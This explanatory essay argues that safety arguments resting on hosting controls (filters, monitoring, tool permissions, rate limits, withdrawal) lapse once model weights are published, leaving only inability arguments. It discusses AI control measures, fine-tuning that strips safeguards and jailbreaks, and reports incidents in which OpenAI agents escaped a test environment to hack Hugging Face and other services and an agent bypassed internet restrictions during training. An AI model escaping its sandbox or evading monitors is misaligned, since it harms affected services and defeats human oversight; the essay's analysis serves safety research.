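# Why opportunity-based risk arguments lapse for open-weight AI models

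## What is the difference between a model that cannot do harm and one that has no chance to?

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and the trained weights then determine what the model computes for any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change it by training it further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning.

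A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, runs on servers its developer controls, and users can reach it only through an interface like a website. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI published in 2019. A model counts as open-weight even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. Research papers often use "open-sourced" to mean the same thing.

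A developer can argue in two ways that a model will not cause some serious harm. In an inability claim, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed and after further training. In an opportunity claim, the developer argues that the deployment denies the model the tools or authorisations it would need, whatever its abilities. A developer can make either claim about a hosted model, but publishing the weights undoes the opportunity claim because anyone who downloads them can supply what the developer withheld.

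The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because "can" covers both. A chatbot with no internet connection can't browse the web, and neither can a model too weak to operate a browser. To tell these cases apart, we have to separate the model's own abilities from the setting it runs in.

### What surrounds a model

A language model does very little on its own. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes its core as a function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software has to turn a user's text into tokens and choose the next token from the scores. Commercial hosts usually add more, such as standing instructions before the user's message, filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to other programs.

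Some of these additions let the model act on the world. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, write for the safety organisation Apollo Research and call them affordances: the resources and openings for affecting the world that a system has available. Internet access is one. A code interpreter, which runs the code that a model writes, is another. (The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word a little differently, for the ways in which things lend themselves to action, such as the walkability of a trail.)

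Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions, which determine how it may use those affordances. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might be allowed to read messages and draft replies but not to send anything.

A scaffold is software that gives a model prompts, memory and tools and links its outputs together to carry out longer tasks. Sharkey and colleagues describe one called "Tree of Thought", in which one model proposes several possible next steps towards an answer, another rates them, and the program continues from the most promising.

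Suppose a company hosts a model that writes working code. A user asks for a program that downloads last year's rainfall records and plots them, and the model writes one that would work. The program remains text on the user's screen because the company hasn't connected the model to an interpreter or a network. Adding both would give the model two new affordances. The company could then set permissions that let the model fetch data but not send any. It could also add a scaffold that runs the program, returns error messages to the model and prompts it for corrections until the plot appears. None of these changes would alter the model's weights.

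### Having an ability and having the chance to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, substantially revised in 2025) distinguishes general from specific ability, citing Honoré (1964) and Mele (2003). In its example, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. An equally well-trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability.

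Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, having a specific ability means having the general ability and meeting some further condition, such as having an opportunity. On a rival view, having a general ability just means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. The disagreement matters little for a safety argument, because on either view a tennis player keeps her general ability when someone takes her racquet away, and she can serve again as soon as someone hands it back.

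General ability is harder to define. On the traditional conditional account, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. There are well-known counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, yet presumably had the ability to make it. In 1968, Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. It may be true that he would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to.

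Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional answer to machine learning. Roughly, they take having a capability to mean that the model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", though they take no position on whether models are agents. Their precise version assumes a test of the task, with a set of queries and a standard of success. The model is able to do the task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across the queries when the best explanation of those outputs is that the model is aiming at the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and any scaffold.

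They also propose a behavioural test for "trying". If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the test, and the evaluator should discard its correct answer. Harding and Sharadin concede that the test is coarse. It cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and for some tasks, such as translation, it may be hard to find a change to the input that leaves the task the same.

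The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that one favourable set-up is enough to establish an ability, so failure in a particular deployment does not show that the ability is missing. Harding and Sharadin also identify the model with its weights and architecture, and count the scaffold as part of the conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold might be better thought of as creating a new model. The convention suits the present question because the weights are what a developer releases.

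They apply the account to a host whose content filter blocks every output of some harmful kind. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such outputs. The model itself, they argue, keeps its generic ability to produce them and lacks only a "deployment-specific" one. In philosophical terms, the filter masks the ability, much as styrofoam packing masks the fragility of a crystal glass.

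Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests without removing its ability to fulfil them. The most prominent technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think it makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks but mostly doesn't change what happens if it does. They point out that it changes the weights little compared with earlier training, that well-chosen prompts get round it, and that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, even unintentionally.

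Lehrer's sweets example has a parallel in refusal training. If the training worked so well that no prompt could elicit an attempt, most people would want to say the ability was gone, although "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, which for a text model depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. The puzzle matters less for published weights, because a holder can retrain the model and so change the probabilities. An inability claim therefore has to cover both the original model and whatever others could realistically turn it into. This is broader than Harding and Sharadin's notion of a missing capability, because they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model and take its success, if the retraining took few resources, as indirect evidence that the original already had the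 ability.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar but finer distinction in their work on auditing. A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. A trained chatbot in cold storage, not loaded onto any machine, is absolutely capable of holding a conversation but not contextually capable of it. Likewise, a system without an internet connection may be absolutely capable of browsing the web but not contextually capable of it.

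Reachable capabilities lie between these, and include all contextual capabilities plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but could use its web browser to find a calculator site and get the sum. They also consider a highly capable system that can only interact with the outside world by talking to researchers through a terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large if it could persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

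The most important point for open-weight models is that changes in affordances alter contextual and reachable capabilities but not absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues treat how widely a system is distributed as one of its affordances, so in their scheme open-sourcing a model suddenly expands its reachable capabilities, even if the model itself does not improve.

The coding model could run the rainfall program if it had an interpreter and a network. Without them, running the program is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Whether it is a reachable capability depends on the user. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors, "and the people looking at them", among the interfaces through which a system's outputs take effect, and a user who pastes the program into her own computer supplies both the interpreter and the network. So even a host who withholds every tool restricts the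 model less than it might appear, at least where a person could complete the harm by hand.

Sharkey and colleagues assess a system, which includes its standing prompts and any database it consults as well as its weights. They hold that a prompt containing the manual for a piece of hacking software may give the system absolute capabilities that the model did not have. Harding and Sharadin would count the prompt among the background conditions instead. The difference is mostly a matter of classification. For anyone assessing weights before publication, both views imply that a failure without the manual is weak evidence about what the same weights will do with it.

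### Safety cases and four ways to argue one

Developers and regulators need to turn such distinctions into checkable arguments. One format is the safety case, which several industries in the United Kingdom already use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it to a particular setting. The paper focuses on catastrophes and suggests that the probability of one during a fixed period should be below a threshold such as 0.1%. The developer describes the systems and the setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting (such as "AI system weights are secure from human actors"), and then argues that neither the parts nor the whole are likely to produce those outcomes. Because the definition specifies a setting, a safety case for a model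 on its developer's servers does not automatically apply to the same model on someone else's.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with ways to show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

- An inability argument is that the robber could not do it whatever the circumstances. Perhaps the robber is an infant who can't yet walk.
- A control argument is that the robber might manage it if free, but is in jail.
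- A trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond and would not, perhaps out of a strong commitment to the law.
- A deference argument hands the question to someone else, as an owner does who hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI case the manager is another AI system, one whose judgement people have reason to trust.

Refusal training bears on trustworthiness, since it concerns what a model would do and not what it could.

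Control arguments are claims about opportunity. Clymer and colleagues describe their general form as the claim that AI systems cannot cause unacceptable outcomes given their developer's control measures, such as isolating a system so that it interacts with the world only through a few watched channels, or having other models monitor its inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues would call these measures limits on affordances. Clymer and colleagues also say that every control argument requires secure weights, because otherwise irresponsible actors could run the system without the measures.

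The fit is imperfect because they also count "unlearning" as control. Unlearning means keeping dangerous knowledge out of a system, for instance by erasing what it has learned about biological weapons. That changes the model rather than its surroundings, so it might survive a change of host, which a jail does not. But they add that developers would have to keep checking that the system had not reacquired the knowledge, so unlearning still depends partly on the host.

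Inability arguments, by contrast, start from the assumption that restrictions have been removed. In the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give, evaluators look for strategies that users or AI systems could pursue if the systems were "unrestricted (e.g. open-sourced)", and then test, after fine-tuning, whether the systems fall short of what those strategies require. The argument therefore addresses the open-weight case from the beginning, even when the developer has no plan to publish anything.

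Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate them as potentially strong evidence but poor at scaling, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. In March 2024, they thought current systems were "utterly incapable" of catastrophe, and expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness and deference. If that order is right, developers will move from an argument that doesn't depend on restrictions to one that requires the weights to be kept secure as models improve.

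### What each claim needs as evidence

Here, the coding model downloading the rainfall records by itself stands in for a harm. An inability claim would be that the model could not write and run a working download program in any realistic setting, whatever tools anyone gave it and however anyone retrained it. That is false, since the model already writes such programs and needs only somewhere to run them. An opportunity claim would be that the model will not download the records, because its host has given it no interpreter and no network connection. That is true for as long as the host keeps things as they are.

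To support an inability claim, evaluators have to try hard to make the model succeed, giving it the interpreter, network access, a good scaffold and fine-tuning, and report that it still falls well short. Sharkey and colleagues note that tests of behaviour can show that something is among a system's absolute capabilities but "cannot conclusively show" that something is not. Evaluators therefore want a margin of safety, since a model that can't write a loop makes a more convincing case for inability than one that gets the download nearly right.

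Almost all the evidence for an opportunity claim is about the host. It would include a list of the tools connected to the model and the permissions on each, tests of whether the model or its users can get round those permissions, and assurance that nobody outside the company has the weights. None of this requires knowing what the model could do with more tools or permissions, which is a large part of the appeal. Stix and colleagues recommend working on deployment, affordances and permissions because researchers still understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly, and they advise granting a system only the minimum permissions its task requires.

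It is often hard to tell from a test result whether a model lacked the ability to do something or the opportunity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists operational context among the elements of any evaluation. This covers how evaluators accessed the model, which tools it had, and how many tokens or queries they allowed it. If a report says only that the coding model "failed to download the data", the cause might be poor programming or the lack of a network connection, and a reader needs the operational context to tell which.

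Some safety standards combine the two claims. Clymer and colleagues summarize an early Anthropic standard as holding that AI systems are likely safe if they cannot replicate autonomously, or if their weights are secure and their actions on the server are monitored well enough. A developer who publishes the weights can rely only on the first condition.

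## Why does the no-opportunity argument fail once weights are public?

Monitoring and secure weights no longer support the safety case after publication because both apply only to the developer's own copy of the model. To see where the case fails, let C(w, a) be the set of tasks that a model with weights w can reliably do with affordances a. Sharkey and colleagues treat scaffolds and guardrails as part of what determines a system's affordances, so a includes them here, along with tools, their permissions and the number of attempts a user gets. In the rainfall example, downloading the records is outside C(w, a) when a is only a chat window, and inside it once a includes an interpreter and a network connection.

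### The argument, premise by premise

A hosted opportunity claim is a developer's claim that the harmful task lies outside C(w, a) for every a the developer permits. The argument below is that publishing the weights defeats this claim.

1. The hosted claim covers only the weights the developer tested and the affordances the developer permits.
2. It therefore gives a reason to expect no harm only while everyone who runs the model keeps to those weights and those affordances.
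3. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, and can run them with affordances the developer never permitted.
4. Among the people who download them, at least one is likely to want the harmful task done and to be able to supply what the model lacks.

Conclusion: after publication, the hosted claim no longer gives a reason to expect no harm.

A model with published weights may well be harmless, but its developer can no longer cite its earlier hosting arrangements as evidence of that.

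Let P be the permitted affordances, A the affordances that any holder could obtain, and W the versions of the weights that any holder could make. The hosted claim is that the harmful task lies outside C(w, a) for every a in P. After publication, the developer needs the task to lie outside C(w′, a′) for every w′ in W and every a′ in A, which is an inability claim. For the coding model, P contains only a chat window, while A contains interpreters that anyone can install for free. An inability claim is true of far fewer models than the hosted claim, and it takes far more evidence to support. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practice mostly fits closed deployment. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria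 they propose for such releases, and most met none.

The claim about the hosted model covers, almost by definition, only the tested weights and permitted affordances, but a developer's evidence is often mixed. Suppose the coding model's host had also tested it with an interpreter and network access, and it had still failed. That result would support an inability claim, and would still do so after the weights were published. The developer would lose only the part of the case that relied on users never having those tools.

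One might object to the second premise that users of hosted models get round limits too. A user can paste the model's code into her own interpreter. Customers have also used hosts' fine-tuning services to override a model's safety training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But in these cases the no-opportunity claim about the hosted model was false for the reason the premise gives, because someone used affordances or weights that the developer hadn't accounted for. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and cut the attacker off. It can do neither once the weights are public.

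### What happens to each control

Nobody seriously disputes the third premise as a general statement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), anyone can download, study, modify, share and use published weights on their own computers or cloud accounts. Each control fails for a slightly different reason, though, so the controls are still worth examining individually.

| Hosted control | What has to be true of whoever runs the model | On a downloaded copy |
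|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | The host's software carries out or refuses each tool request | The holder writes that software and connects any tool |
| Input and output filters | Every request and reply passes through the host's filter | The holder leaves the filter out |
| Monitoring | The host can see the traffic | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The host counts requests and stops serving above a limit | Only the holder's hardware and budget set a limit |
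| Identity checks | Users have to apply to the host for access | Anyone with the file can run it |
| Account bans | The host can refuse to serve a particular person | There is no account to close |
| Updates | Everyone uses the version the host serves | Each holder decides whether to install a new version |

A language model only produces text. When a hosted assistant searches the web, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the host's program reads it and performs the search. Tool permissions are rules in that program rather than properties of the model, so copying the weights does not copy them. A developer can write the same rules into a licence, but a licence works only if people keep to it or someone enforces it. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions do not reliably carry over to altered versions uploaded to sharing platforms.

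Filters are separate programs too, though a developer can publish them with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this can be very valuable, but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable the filters. Tse and colleagues write that published filters help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards. These are good reasons to publish a filter, but they don't help a developer argue that someone hostile who has the weights could not do harm.

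A rate limit can do more than slow people down, because it can also keep their chance of success low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets a crucial step of the harmful task right once in 500 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If the host stops each user after 20 attempts, a user has about a 4% chance of at least one success. A holder who makes 2,000 attempts on her own machine has about a 98% chance, provided she can recognise the right answer. In the notation above, the step lies outside C(w, a) for the hosted user and inside it for the holder, although both have the same weights and tools. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that people who run a model themselves may face no usage limits, depending on their hardware.

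A host uses identity checks, monitoring and bans together to find out who its customers are, detect misuse and remove the people responsible. Casper and colleagues explain that this is possible because users generally reach a closed model through an interface that its deployer controls, and that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model in the same way. Toh and Jain add that the developer also loses the ability to investigate abuse, and that it loses each of these controls "with respect to that copy" of the model.

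Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host, which may check identities, filter outputs and ban abusers as the original developer would. Tse and colleagues therefore see download platforms and downstream companies as the main remaining places for identity checks and usage monitoring. Such controls probably reduce casual misuse, but they can't restore the no-opportunity argument, because someone who intends harm can run the model on her own computer instead.

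Updates fail in a similar way. A host can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but people who have downloaded published weights may never install the fix, and the developer cannot recall the old version.

### The framework's account of lost control

Tse and colleagues did much the same for a whole risk-management regime. They started from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, identified the many protocols that assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and proposed replacements for open-weight releases. The earlier framework treated the release of models in its middle band of risk as tolerable only with extra safeguards: identity checks on users, restrictions on the interface's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three depend on the developer controlling the interface. Z.AI publishes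 weights itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the loss of these safeguards.

Tse and colleagues analyse risk along four dimensions, two of which correspond closely to the symbols above. The deployment environment is the context in which a model runs, including its users, surrounding tools and infrastructure, regulation and oversight. They write that a change in this environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same, which is the case of a new a with the old w. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, such as a hostile user, a flaw in the model or an operator's mistake. Publishing the weights widens the range of both. The same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse in a published model than in a hosted one, and they conclude that developers should set the capability threshold for release lower.

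How much lower depends on who the holders are. Tse and colleagues describe four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't modify the weights. They rely on existing software for running models, and on published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways round safeguards.
- Skilled developers have a single computing node (one machine, usually with several processors) and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
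- Professional teams can carry out full fine-tuning, build agents around the model and optimise the whole system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

A host can serve some of these people and turn others away, but a developer who publishes weights gives all four tiers access to the model. The inability claim must therefore hold for the highest tier, so Tse and colleagues say that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

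The tiers also address a problem with the definition of W. With unlimited resources, a holder could retrain any model into any other model of the same architecture, so every inability claim would be false. Casper and colleagues make a related point about safeguards: enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so defenders can only hope to make the work laborious enough. A usable inability claim therefore has to specify how much money, skill and time a holder might have. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving these assumptions implicit or inconsistent. He proposes that they specify six attributes of an attacker before running any evaluation: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, finances and time horizon. He considers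 this especially urgent for open weights, because the developer has to anticipate the attacker before release.

### How many holders it takes

The fourth premise, that some holder will be both willing and able, is the most open to dispute. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. Publication makes the weights available, but using them also takes hardware, money and technical skill. Most people lack what the largest models require, and Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. So not every holder can supply what the developer withheld. But the argument requires only one who is willing and able, and a large number of downloads makes it much more likely that such a person exists.

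Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of both wanting the harmful task done and managing to supply what is missing. On average, two of them will do both. If the holders are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 13.5%, so there is about an 86% chance that at least one does.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1% threshold for the probability of a catastrophe. If harm reliably followed once someone supplied the missing piece, the release would meet that threshold only if each of the 100,000 holders had less than about a 1 in 100 million chance of supplying it. A developer probably could not establish a probability that low by studying users.

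100,000 holders is a reasonable estimate. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had over 3 million monthly downloads from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor count of holders, since one person or automated system may download the same file many times. But if only one download in thirty came from a separate holder, a single month's downloads would still amount to 100,000 holders.

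The independence assumption matters more, and it can overstate the risk. A developer usually doesn't know the rate, and much of the uncertainty concerns obstacles that all the holders share. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that nobody can supply the missing piece and that 1 in 25,000 holders both can and wants to. The average rate is still 1 in 50,000, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 49%, because there is a half chance that nobody can succeed, however many people download the weights. An obstacle that stops everyone should therefore reassure a developer much more than one that stops nearly everyone. An inability claim is a claim that the first kind of obstacle exists.

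Sharing between holders, however, raises the risk. Tse and colleagues stress that people in the lower tiers don't need to make difficult modifications themselves, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. As an example with invented numbers, the 1 in 50,000 could combine a 1 in 500 chance that a holder wants to do the harm with a 1 in 100 chance that a holder who wants to has the skill. Once a skilled holder publishes a version that needs no skill, skill no longer limits who can do the harm, so the expected number of willing and able holders rises from 2 to 200. The person who publishes it may not intend any harm, since some people just dislike refusals. Users of a hosted model can share tricks too, but the host can read about them and block them.

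People can republish only what fits in a file, such as altered weights or scaffolds, so republishing matters most when the missing piece is software or know-how rather than a laboratory or a rack of processors.

There is good evidence that some holders do behave like this. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Attempts to cause a catastrophe are presumably far rarer, and nobody has a well-founded estimate of how often holders would make them. But people have already circulated harmful versions of published models many times.

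### Why trustworthiness claims lapse too

A developer might concede that the harmful task is in C(w, a) but argue that the model would decline to do it. Sharkey and colleagues call such a tendency a propensity. Because a propensity comes from training and is stored in the weights, one might expect a trustworthiness claim to still hold after publication, even though a control claim does not.

Clymer and colleagues nevertheless require secure weights for trustworthiness arguments too. A developer who tests a model's propensities learns about one set of weights. Anyone who holds those weights can fine-tune them, often at little cost, on data chosen to change what the model is inclined to do. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the released model provides little information about its derivatives, which nobody has to evaluate before use. Similarly, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*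 (2025) explicitly limits its account of trustworthiness to the deployment conditions that the safety case specifies.

A holder can undermine the claim that a model is trustworthy even without modifying its weights, because developers often rely on how the model is hosted to support that claim. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could dismiss the risk of jailbreaks by showing that moderation stops users from experimenting long enough to find one. A holder can experiment for months without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues also doubt that anyone can rule out rare failures in a large population of AI systems. They therefore recommend having several systems check one another, so that a catastrophe would require many of them to misbehave together, but a holder may run one copy with nothing checking it.

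Part of the claim survives, because someone who runs the model as released and doesn't want to misuse it still benefits from whatever good behaviour its developer trained into it. But that benefit is less secure than it sounds. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss-of-control risks off their framework's list because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes these risks worse than proprietary release does. That may be a fair summary of the evidence so far. But if a developer's case against loss of control relies on monitors to catch a misbehaving model, the developer can no longer count on those monitors once the weights are public, just as with misuse, and a lack of evidence of extra harm doesn't change that.

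Deference claims have the same problem. An AI adviser's judgment that a model is safe on its developer's servers doesn't cover the versions that people will make from the public weights. To cover those, the adviser would have to judge that no realistic version of the model could do the harm, which is an inability claim that rests on the adviser's authority.

Developers who publish weights must therefore rely on inability arguments. For now this is less limiting than it might seem, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and the methods for supporting control, trustworthiness and deference arguments as not yet so. Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, only a developer that hosts the model and has not published its weights can try to make one of the other arguments.

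## Why can a developer withdraw tools but not published weights?

Every use of a hosted model requires the host's cooperation. If the company behind the coding model has given it a network connection, the company can change its own program to remove that connection for everyone from the next request onwards. It can also stop serving the model altogether.

Once someone has downloaded published weights, they can run the model on their own machine without sending the developer any further requests that it could refuse. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish using the evidence it has at the time, whereas a developer that hosts its model can revise its decision later.

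### How fast a host can act

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order that day barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of partners could use. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

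Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied shortly before 9:58pm, and the next attempt failed at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The log covers only one user, and others may have lost access earlier or later, but Anthropic was withdrawing a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

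The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 got the classifier, even those who would have preferred the old version.

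The suspension probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. One of these was Kimi K2.7. Zhang lists its predecessor, Kimi K2, among the leading open-weight models of 2025. Suspending a hosted model achieves little if people can do the same thing with weights they already hold. The case is stronger evidence that a host can act quickly than that acting does much good.

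A host can also withdraw a model on weak grounds. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic thought was no reason for "recalling a commercial model". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce. Scientists who hold the weights don't have this problem. Irreversibility therefore benefits people who rely on a model, even though it also makes the mistaken release of a dangerous model permanent.

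### A host has to notice first

In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a research report before anyone had shown that the technique had caused harm. In July 2026 the harm came first, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until July 20.

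In an August post, OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code. It also paused some aspects of training for two weeks. These measures may have prevented further attacks, but the models had already hacked five services.

OpenAI found a second gap in September, with much less at stake. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions during a training run on September 20 and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI conceded that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The assumption that the model had no internet access was an opportunity claim, and it was false even though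 the model was running in OpenAI's own training environment.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. As worded, the pause on inference covered only use with tools, so people could still use the same models without them.

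The delay was longer than OpenAI had planned for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it monitors. Detection has a different drawback for Anthropic, which says it has lost goodwill with customers by keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

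The developer of a published model can't detect misuse this way. It may learn of misuse from victims or researchers, perhaps long afterwards, and it has no service to suspend.

### What a developer can take back

A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights can take down its own download page and ask sharing platforms to do the same. Kapoor and colleagues explain that this stops further downloads there but does not revoke existing copies, which people can keep sharing over peer-to-peer networks.

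Weights can spread this way even when the developer never offered them to the general public. Meta released the language model LLaMA 1 with restrictions on who could use it, but its weights leaked online in March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues cite the model as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce or verify, so weights released under them may in effect be public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But motivated people can still find a copy that someone has uploaded elsewhere or kept on their own machine. Other developers may also have built the model into their products, which keep its flaws until someone replaces or patches it.

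### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people manage one seriously harmful use of a model each month. If the model's host notices and stops this after two weeks, we should expect about 0.5 harmful uses.

If the weights are public and nobody can stop the misuse, its rate will still fall as newer models outclass this one and misusers switch to them. If the rate halves every year, the expected total is the integral of 2^(−t/12) over all future months t, which is 12/ln 2, or about 17 harmful uses. This is roughly 35 times as many as in the hosted case.

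The ratio doesn't depend on how common misuse is at the start, since a lower starting rate reduces both totals equally. It depends on how long the model stays useful to misusers and on how soon the host stops them. With the same yearly halving, a slower host does much worse:

| When the misuse stops | Expected harmful uses |
|---|---|
| After two weeks | 0.5 |
| After six months | 5.1 |
| After one year | 8.7 |
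| After three years | 15.1 |
| Never (published weights) | 17.3 |

A host that takes three years to notice does little better than a developer who published. But a developer who delists published weights after two weeks may prevent most of the harm. If delisting stopped nine in ten of the later harmful uses, the expected total would be about 2.2 harmful uses, which is far below 17 but more than four times the figure for a host that acts after two weeks.

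The starting rates would probably differ, because a host's filters and account checks prevent some misuse from the start. The example also counts harm that people would have caused anyway with another model. That may be a large share of the total, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The yearly halving is a guess, and better scaffolds could keep an old model useful for longer.

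The relevant measure for a catastrophe is the chance that it happens at all. Suppose misuse of the model would initially cause catastrophes at an average rate of one per century. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.04% over two weeks of hosting, and about 1.4% over the whole life of the published weights if the rate halves as before. The 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues suggest lies between these figures, so hosting the model could be acceptable even if publishing it is not.

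This assumes that the host gets some warning, such as failed attempts or suspicious requests. If the first sign is the catastrophe itself, the host has no reason to withdraw the model beforehand, and the chance of a catastrophe is the same 1.4%, other things being equal. Being able to withdraw a model therefore helps most against harms that people repeat or prepare for in ways the host can see. It helps much less against a harm that takes one session and looks like ordinary use until it succeeds.

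### Keeping the option to publish later

A developer can host a model now and publish its weights later, but can't go back to hosting it exclusively after publishing them. This gives a developer who is unsure about a model some reason to host it first, even if publishing looks better on current evidence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a harmless model is worth 10 units more than only hosting it, and that publishing a dangerous one is worth 40 units less. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now has an expected value 5 units higher than hosting it forever (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5).

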